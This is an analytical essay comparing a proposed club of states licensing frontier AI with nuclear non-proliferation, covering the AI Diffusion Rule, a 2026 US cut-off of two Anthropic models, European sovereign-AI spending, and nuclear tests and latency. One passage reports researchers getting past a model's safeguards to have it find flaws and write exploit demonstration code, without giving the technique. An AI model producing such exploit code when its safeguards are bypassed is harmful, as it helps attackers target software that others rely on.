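Governments are open about their AI programmes. In a post on X on 1 December 2026, President Macron listed France's achievements since 2017, including a rise from 3 to 32 start-ups worth more than a billion dollars and 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity reserved for data centres. France had installed 0.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2025. Macron added that Europeans did not want simply to consume other people's innovations. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and released a national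 model, Falcon, in 2023. Swiss public universities released another, Apertus, in 2025.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has also promoted these programmes, touring capitals to tell governments that every country needs its own AI, which would mostly run on his company's chips. No company could lawfully have promoted national nuclear weapons programmes in this way.

However, prestige may be easier to satisfy in AI than in nuclear weapons. The European Union is funding a model called EUROPA, which a group led by the Italian company Domyn is developing. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that it will have more than 400 billion parameters, work in all 24 official EU languages and be free to download. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a Commission statement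 that the model would show that "we can match the best while staying true to our values". The American company Meta released an open model of about EUROPA's size in July 2024. EUROPA could therefore work well in Lithuanian or Maltese, and be a source of pride, without coming near the frontier.

A licensing regime that limited only the largest training runs would leave governments free to build models like this one. It would provoke them more if it included a public list of the states fit to go further, because the list would create a new ranking of states. The United States published such a list in January 2025.

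### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted every country into tiers for buying advanced AI chips.

| Tier | Members | Chips they could buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost as many as they wanted |
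| Middle | Well over 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 per country up to the end of 2027, and more for approved companies or governments that signed a security agreement |
| Bottom | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | None |

The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. Anyone in the middle tier could still use those models over the internet, so the rule, much like the licensing proposals, targeted building and large-scale hosting. No government outside the United States had agreed to it. The rule put ten European Union member states in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one.

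The governments in the middle tier mostly asked to be moved to a higher one. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers objected that their country, a close American ally, ranked below Germany. American companies also objected. Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it appeared, and Microsoft warned that middle-tier customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

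On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That week President Trump visited the Gulf, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The old limit was 50,000 over three years.

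Emery-Xu and colleagues had predicted this kind of erosion for an exclusive club. The Emirati government got what it wanted with money and diplomacy, and did not need its own chip industry. But the episode can't show what states would do after years in a lower tier, because the limits never applied to them.

One large programme did follow, four weeks after the rule appeared. On 11 February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. It included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The ambition was older than the rule, although the timing looks like provocation. The Decoder points out that the Commission had announced seven smaller AI facilities in December 2024, and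 that the head of the German AI Association was calling for a "European CERN for AI" in 2021. The gigafactories would also need the chips that the rule restricted, so the plan made more sense for a buyer expecting to win an exemption than for one preparing to do without them.

### The cut-off in order

The disputes of 2026 were about using AI. They began in April, when the company Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on, but no European institution could see the results. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access.

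In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, then told reporters that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers under the EU's AI Act took effect in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in principle by 1 June to give ENISA access. Officials still had to settle how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

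On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, was available only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the American government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

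Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that the technique was narrow, exposed only minor flaws that were already known, and did not justify recalling a commercial product. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

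Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including older Anthropic models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, though it says that researchers at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were very strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere.

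On 26 June the American government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. It made no comparable promises to other governments, and was still negotiating with American officials over when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

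Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the American government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A European customer who had signed contracts with both companies as insurance could have lost access to the newest models of both.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version, 5.1. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission's new legal powers had taken effect on 2 August, but it has not said whether they affected ENISA's access.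 If they did, a large market can obtain some access by regulating its suppliers, at far less cost than competing with them. But access for testing doesn't guarantee service to a bank or a hospital.

### How close this was to exclusion

The cut-off differs from an exclusive licensing regime in ways that limit what we can infer from it. One government imposed it on one company over a technical dispute, without a treaty or a vote, and nothing suggests that it was meant to put pressure on Europe. The order barred foreigners from using two models but left them free to train their own. It also deprived Americans of the same models for most of the period, so it looked less like an insult to any particular country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nonetheless calls it an escalation in American use of export controls,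 and advises companies to plan how they would check their users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners.

The harm was also small. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short a time for customers to rebuild a business around it, and they could go back to Anthropic's previous model. In the earlier example of building as insurance, a year without access cost a state $40 billion, and its own system recovered half of that. At the same rate, an 18-day cut-off would cost about $2 billion, and the state's own system would recover about $1 billion. A share in a joint project cost $10 billion a year, so a government using these figures would need to expect about six months of cut-off every year before joining was worthwhile.

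Governments should worry more about what the order revealed about r. Before June, a cautious official could imagine that the United States might cut off its allies by name in a trade war. Afterwards, the official also knew that their country could lose a model by accident on a Friday evening, without having done anything. A longer cut-off of a model that hospitals and power companies had used for years would do far more damage, and one short episode isn't enough evidence to rule that out.

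A lasting regime could provoke a stronger reaction than the 18-day cut-off did. But the reaction could be weaker if the regime barred only development and kept access open, because it would not take away the access Europeans were angry to lose in June.

### What Europeans said and what they bought

French politicians were unusually united in calling for more independence. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* collects statements by party leaders from the radical left to the far right, nearly all of whom wanted it. Gabriel Attal, who leads Macron's party, called Anthropic the Americans' Strait of Hormuz, the channel through which much of the world's oil passes. Bruno Retailleau of the conservative Republicans wanted France to treat AI as part of its sovereignty, as it had treated nuclear technology, but he also told Anthropic's chief executive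 that he would be welcome in Paris, which suggests he was willing to bring the company to France instead of competing with it.

With a presidential election due in 2027, such statements carried little political risk. At the Commission, Regnier demanded equal treatment for the EU as a customer, telling Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder reports.

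Businesses reacted least. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says most European companies still put productivity and performance ahead of full control over their AI. Many keep using American providers because the service is better. Some are becoming more open to mixing American and European suppliers, which would partly protect them from a cut-off even without a European frontier model.

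Spending is better evidence than statements, but most of the European programmes that officials now present as answers to dependence began before June 2026. According to Brookings, five American technology firms are investing more than $700 billion in 2026. The figures below compare each sum with that total, with euros converted at $1.15.

| Programme | Known since | Announced size | Time the five American firms take to spend as much |
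| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU gigafactories | February 2025 | Up to €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private | 18 days |
| Germany's Next Frontier AI contest | December 2025 | €125 million | Under 2 hours |
| European Future AI Initiative | By February 2026, launched in December | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | About 14 hours |
| Some 30 joint company projects | December 2026 | Over €3 billion | Just under 2 days |

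Not all the American money goes into training models, but the comparison also overstates European spending, because the European sums cover several years.

The gigafactories are by far the largest item. The EU opened the competition to build up to seven of them on 30 July, a month after the cut-off ended. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the plan dates from February 2025 and an informal call had already drawn 77 proposals. The project grants it lists add up to at most €5 billion from the EU, which member states will match. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is for the first phase. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and that the gigafactories should start operating within 18 months of signing. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American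 chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

Those letters help distinguish the two motives. A government that mainly feared an American cut-off would worry about chips first, since Washington has restricted them for longer than it has restricted models. With American chips, the gigafactories could protect Europe from another order like the one in June, because nobody can remotely withdraw a model that Europeans train and run themselves. But a revived Diffusion Rule would still stop Europe from replacing the chips as they aged.

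EUROPA fits the same pattern. The Commission chose it about a week after the cut-off, but the contest had opened on 13 February, as EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, announced at the time.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the programme that looks most like a response to exclusion. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a laboratory that will pool public computing power and private investment. It is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, and should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

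Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the French presidency puts the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners are to contribute over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include AMD and the computing arm of the German retailer Schwarz. The seven governments are still studying whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year.

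That many hours would keep about 11,400 processors running day and night. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will make that many chips every 17 hours this year. If the processors were as fast as H100s and all worked on a single model for a year, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, seven or eight times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. In practice the laboratory will divide the time among many projects.

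EFAI also isn't trying to build a European equivalent of Fable 5. Libnanews lists its interests as models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for science, chosen partly because commercial returns are too distant for most investors. Germany's contest takes the same approach. Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI* says the organisers want to skip the current race in language models and leapfrog to the next frontier. This may be a sensible way to spend a small budget, and if it works, Europe could gain a position in whatever replaces today's models, but it wouldn't help a company that loses access to today's models next year.

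The plan for the laboratory also seems to predate the cut-off. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative that France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, published on 6 February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported research priorities close to EFAI's and said that funding, location and leadership were undecided. EFAI appears to be the same project with one word of its name changed. If so, it started at least eight months late, despite the shock of the cut-off in June. The cut-off may still have helped to raise the money, which nobody had committed in February.

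Von der Leyen's remarks at the Paris meeting lend some support to that reading. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) quotes her as saying that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe must therefore invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Eight large companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, promised to work together on computing capacity, chip design and industrial AI. Eighty companies presented the 30 or so projects, worth more than €3 billion.

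If the cut-off caused all of these company projects and all of EFAI's funding, which is surely an overestimate, it produced a little over €4 billion in new money. In November von der Leyen told European leaders that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The new money would be less than 1% of that. She promised a proposal on how to finance the rest, and the leaders agreed to return to AI in February 2027. A large financing plan then would be much stronger evidence of provocation than anything European governments have done so far.

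EFAI's seven founders included five of the ten EU members in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, but only two of the seventeen in the middle tier, Poland and Luxembourg. If resentment of a lower rank were the main cause, a larger share of the middle tier should have joined. The resources view explains this better, because the top tier contained most of the EU's larger economies.

### Britain, India, Japan and Canada

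The four countries outside the EU that might most plausibly react to the cut-off also had national programmes before it happened. India approved its AI mission in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, and a year later picked a start-up, Sarvam, to build an Indian model. Canada announced a C$2 billion plan for domestic computing power in December 2024. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million. In December 2025 the press reported that Japan's government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model, with SoftBank among the companies involved. Even the largest of these sums, Japan's, equals only three or four days of investment by the five American firms. Only new spending beyond these plans would count towards the exclusion effect.

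Britain has the least reason to feel shut out. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release and was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos. Techzine reports, citing an unnamed insider, that even the institute did not get version 5.1. In India, companies with a choice have kept buying. Anthropic has announced a partnership in which Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest firms, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees.

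EFAI is the closest existing match to the coalition of middle powers that Leicht proposed, but all seven of its founders are EU members. Its public consortium is to be open to other states. The launch does not commit members to the large advance pledges Leicht recommended, and the only chipmaker named is American.

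## What it changes that AI needs no test explosion

If seven governments launched a European AI laboratory, no single event would show that it had reached the frontier. Nuclear programmes usually produce such an event. Eight of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons announced that they had them by exploding one. The lack of an equivalent in AI affects how easily other states can punish a newcomer and how strongly they react to it.

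### What a test does

A nuclear test shows engineers whether their design works and shows everyone else that the state has a bomb. The government may become more popular at home, its rivals become frightened, and other countries have a clear reason to punish it.

India's 1974 test was worth more as an announcement than as a step towards a usable weapon. Two years earlier, US State Department analysts had judged that India's strongest incentive might be the status of a nuclear power. They called a test's strategic significance "negligible" because India was years away from being able to deter China. Both assessments appear in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

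India's test alarmed Washington more than it changed other countries' plans. In the U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee*, written soon after the explosion, officials warned of a "chain reaction" in which as many as ten more states might acquire some nuclear capability. They thought a low-key American response would make this likelier, and admitted that the response so far had been muted. Only three more states have built a bomb since then, and only Pakistan was plausibly responding to India. Even Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had decided on a weapons programme in early 1972, in reaction to India's programme and before the test. Indira Gandhi knew of his decision from intelligence reports, and it may have influenced her own.

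In 1998 Pakistan tested nuclear weapons 17 days after India did. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* points out that Pakistan had lived with a demonstrated Indian nuclear capability for more than twenty years, and that scientists in both countries seemed to be waiting only for a political decision. India's tests led Pakistan to reveal a bomb it could already build.

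Those tests also proved less about the weapons than the two governments claimed. India said its largest device exploded with the force of 43,000 tons of TNT. The seismologist Terry Wallace estimated that day's yield at 10,000 to 15,000 tons, and found no trace of the two smaller explosions that India announced two days later. Pakistan had reportedly obtained a design that China had tested in 1966, so its tests were probably more useful as a demonstration than as an experiment.

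### Bombs without tests

A state can build a bomb without testing it. The United States had not tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, because its scientists were confident it would work. The bomb tested in New Mexico three weeks earlier was a different design that used plutonium. Israel has never confirmed a test, and South Africa built six weapons without a known one. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash that some experts attribute to a nuclear explosion, and *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley 2020) discusses a possible test in the South Atlantic.

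According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, South Africa completed its first full-scale device in 1977. It planned a trial that August without highly enriched uranium, because it did not yet have enough, and a real explosion in 1978. Soviet satellites found the test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* credits pressure from the United States, the Soviet Union and France with helping to stop the test. Preventing this visible event did not keep South Africa from building its six weapons.

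The absence of a test therefore separates AI from most nuclear programmes, but not all. South Africa built bombs without testing them, and because its government did not admit to having had them until 1993, they also brought it no public celebration and no penalty for a nuclear explosion.

### Penalties that need a trigger

The American law that punished India and Pakistan in 1998 had a precise trigger. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001) explains that under this law, the Glenn Amendment, the president had to sanction any non-nuclear-weapon state that received or detonated a nuclear explosive device, defined as one designed to release more energy than a pound of TNT. The president could delay the sanctions for at most 30 days of a session of Congress and could not waive them alone. The sanctions ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, barred American banks from lending to the government,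 and committed the United States to opposing international loans.

President Clinton imposed these sanctions on each country two days after its first tests. Other governments acted quickly too. Japan suspended loans to India reportedly worth nearly $1 billion.

Pakistan escaped penalties more easily before it tested. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. But from 1982 to 1990, when Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, presidential waivers allowed aid to continue, as the Arms Control Association notes. From 1985, another law allowed military aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Pakistan probably gained the capability to build one during the 1980s, but presidents went on certifying until October 1989, which they could not have done after a test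 explosion.

India's description of its 1974 test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion" also made a response harder to agree on. American officials observed that no strict laws or meaningful political limits applied to such a test by a state outside the NPT. India still lost much of the foreign technical help for its civilian programme, but when Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, the Soviet Union stepped in.

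A clear trigger such as a nuclear test gets sanctions imposed quickly but does not make them last. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* describes how Congress lost interest in the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and by July the Senate had voted 98 to 0 to exempt the financing of farm exports. In October 1999 Congress let the president waive nearly all the sanctions, including older restrictions on Pakistan. Seventeen months after its tests, Pakistan was in a better position under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush waived what remained of these sanctions. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says the tests led Washington to recognise India as a de facto nuclear power and to seek closer relations with it.

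An AI club would have trouble writing a trigger as good as the one in the Glenn Amendment. Finke examines the conditions under which an AI treaty should loosen its limits, and finds that those that best capture the danger are usually the hardest to verify. The same trade-off applies to conditions for imposing penalties. A limit on training computation is easy to write down, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve. A test of what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but outsiders need access to the model to run it, and they may still disagree about the results, as OpenAI and Irregular did over how well Astra attacks hardened systems. Any club member that wanted to keep selling to the accused state could argue that the state had not met the condition for penalties.

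In the rule for building, the chance of a penalty (q) can be split into three parts: the chance that others detect the programme (d), the chance that they agree it breaks the rules (a), and the chance that they then act (e).

q = d × a × e

The figures here are invented, and the penalty S is 50 in both cases.

| Case | d | a | e | q | qS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear test | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 36 |
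| A frontier AI programme | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 13 |

In this example, detection is only slightly less likely for AI than for nuclear weapons. The expected penalty falls mostly because of disagreement over what the club has detected.

A state can also advance in steps that are too small to punish. Suppose a quarrel with the state would do the club 10 units of harm, and a rival frontier programme would do it 40. The club would punish a state that built the programme in one step. If the state takes five steps that each do 8 units of harm, no single step does enough to justify a quarrel. A far-sighted club would punish the first step to prevent the other four, but it would have to persuade all its members that the other four were coming.

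### Latency under a civilian label

Many states have kept the means to make material for a bomb without building one. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define nuclear latency as having a working plant that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that had such a capability between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons.

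The restraint looks greater if the count excludes the six states that had the bomb before the NPT opened for signature. Of the other 25, 21 (84%) did not build one. The definition is broad enough to include countries such as Romania that had a single plant, and we cannot tell from the figures how many of the 25 ever wanted a bomb. Still, the figures show that a state can come close to a forbidden capability and stay there for decades.

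Countries also enrich uranium to fuel reactors. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that some are considering their own enrichment plants to guard against fuel shortages, now that the United States has passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Other governments then have to guess whether a plant is meant for fuel or weapons. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark argue in *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022) that this uncertainty affects how willing the United States is to cooperate with a state that could build nuclear weapons but hasn't.

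Latency may give a state some of the security of a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to become targets in military disputes. Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design in 2017 and found no such effect. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a later book chapter, argues that latency can make a state safer but can also cause instability.

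AI should produce more latent states than nuclear technology did, because nearly every large economy wants data centres and few need enrichment plants. The last step could also take less time. In 1974 American officials thought the most likely new nuclear powers, apart from Israel, were three to ten years from a first test. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months and a plan to build a much larger one in twelve. A state that already had a suitable data centre and the staff to run it would need less time than that.

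However, AI latency erodes quickly. If the computing power used in frontier training runs grows nearly fourfold a year, as Belfield thinks possible, a data centre that could match today's largest run would supply about a quarter of the computing power a leader uses next year and a sixteenth the year after. By contrast, an enrichment plant from the 1980s can still enrich uranium to bomb grade. To stay close to the AI frontier, a state has to keep buying chips, which gives the club repeated chances to notice and refuse.

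### DeepSeek's release as a test

A public release is the closest thing AI has to a test explosion. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that, by the company's own figures, roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on several math and programming tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The investor Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

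R1's release revealed a capability and alarmed rivals, much as a bomb test would. It may also have hastened some imitation. Ten days later, India's technology minister said the country would develop its own large model, though it had funded its AI mission ten months earlier. As with Pakistan in 1998, the shock seems to have affected India's timing more than its ambition.

Outsiders could check R1 far more thoroughly than seismologists could check India's bombs, because anyone could download it. Many reports still wrongly said that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model and left out the research and the hardware.

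The penalties had little to do with how capable R1 was. Italy, Australia and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek's services over privacy and data security. In Washington, R1 gave supporters of tighter chip controls a new argument. In April the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with earlier rules, and in July it agreed to let them resume. No law required sanctions within days against a developer that reached R1's level.

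Releasing a model openly can also weaken the urge to copy it. India's nuclear tests gave Pakistan nothing it could use, but a government alarmed by R1 could install it the same day. A closed model would cause the same fear without giving other governments anything to install.

Prestige from an AI release also fades faster than prestige from a nuclear test. After 1998 nobody doubted that India had nuclear weapons, and it never had to test again to prove it. An AI developer loses its place within months unless it releases something better. Benchmark scores confer even less prestige, since developers choose which ones to publish and public tests favor some models over others. A state defying a licensing regime might publish nothing, but it would forgo the attention that DeepSeek received.

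### What outsiders can see

More than 300 monitoring stations are used to detect nuclear explosions, and governments usually know about a test within hours, but they have often failed to anticipate one. India surprised American intelligence in 1974 and again in 1998. A post-mortem on the first failure found that policymakers had given India's programme a low priority and that analysts had reported less and less on it during the 20 months before the test. Early warning did help in 1977, when satellites found South Africa's test site, and late in 1995 India reportedly backed away from a test after strong American pressure.

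Outsiders get an earlier warning with AI than with nuclear weapons, but they understand it less well. Other governments should notice something as large as a frontier data centre long before anyone trains a model there, but they can't tell from the building or its electricity use whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Scher expects secret AI research, which needs far fewer chips, to be harder to find than past weapons programmes.

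Early but ambiguous signs produce many false accusations. Suppose 5 of every 100 suspected programmes really break the rules. This figure and the rates below are invented.

| Sign | How often it appears at violators | How often it appears elsewhere | Share of those accused who are violators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear explosion | 95% | 0.1% | 98% |
| A very large data centre | 80% | 20% | 17% |
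| A very large data centre closed to inspectors | 60% | 1% | 76% |

If the club punished every state with a very large data centre, about five in six of its targets would be innocent. Refusing inspectors is much better evidence of guilt, and it is also easier to judge. Members would only have to agree on whether a state declared its data centres and opened them to inspectors, not on whether a model is at the frontier. The enrichment law applied to Pakistan in 1979 used a similar test, because it covered equipment outside international safeguards, though presidents later found reasons to set it aside.

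A right to inspect does little if nobody uses it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, and that no member has ever done so. An excluded state might not have agreed to inspection at all. The club could make inspection a condition of selling it chips, as Belfield proposes, but the state would no longer need to accept if it found another supplier.

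### What a defiant state would gain from ambiguity

Because AI needs no test explosion, a state that defies the club can expect a smaller penalty. Rivals also have less cause to respond with programmes of their own, and those programmes would reduce the value of what the state had built. But the state gains less prestige. In the invented figures above, the expected penalty fell by 23 points, so a state would be more inclined to build even if it lost 20 points' worth of prestige.

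The total number of programmes could still fall, because each one would inspire fewer others. If F states start on their own and every programme prompts R more on average, with R below 1, the total is

F / (1 − R)

Suppose that two states start programmes on their own when programmes end in a test, and three when they do not. If removing the test also cuts R, the average number of further programmes each one provokes, from 0.5 to 0.2, the total falls from 4 to 3.75. If it cuts R from 0.2 to 0.1, the total rises from 2.5 to 3.3. The nuclear record is closer to the second case, because the chain reaction that American officials feared in 1974 never came. The lack of a test would therefore prevent little imitation in AI. The weaker penalty probably matters more, and in this respect AI would be somewhat harder to contain than nuclear weapons were.

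The lack of a test explosion would matter most below the frontier, where a state can truthfully call a data centre civilian for years. It would also matter more to states with more to fear from sanctions. India suffered less than Pakistan from the penalties of 1998 and outlasted them, so a vaguer trigger for sanctions would have changed little for a country of its size. Pakistan had $32 billion of foreign debt and soon faced the prospect of default. A state in that position would gain far more from a programme whose critics could never fully agree on what it had done.
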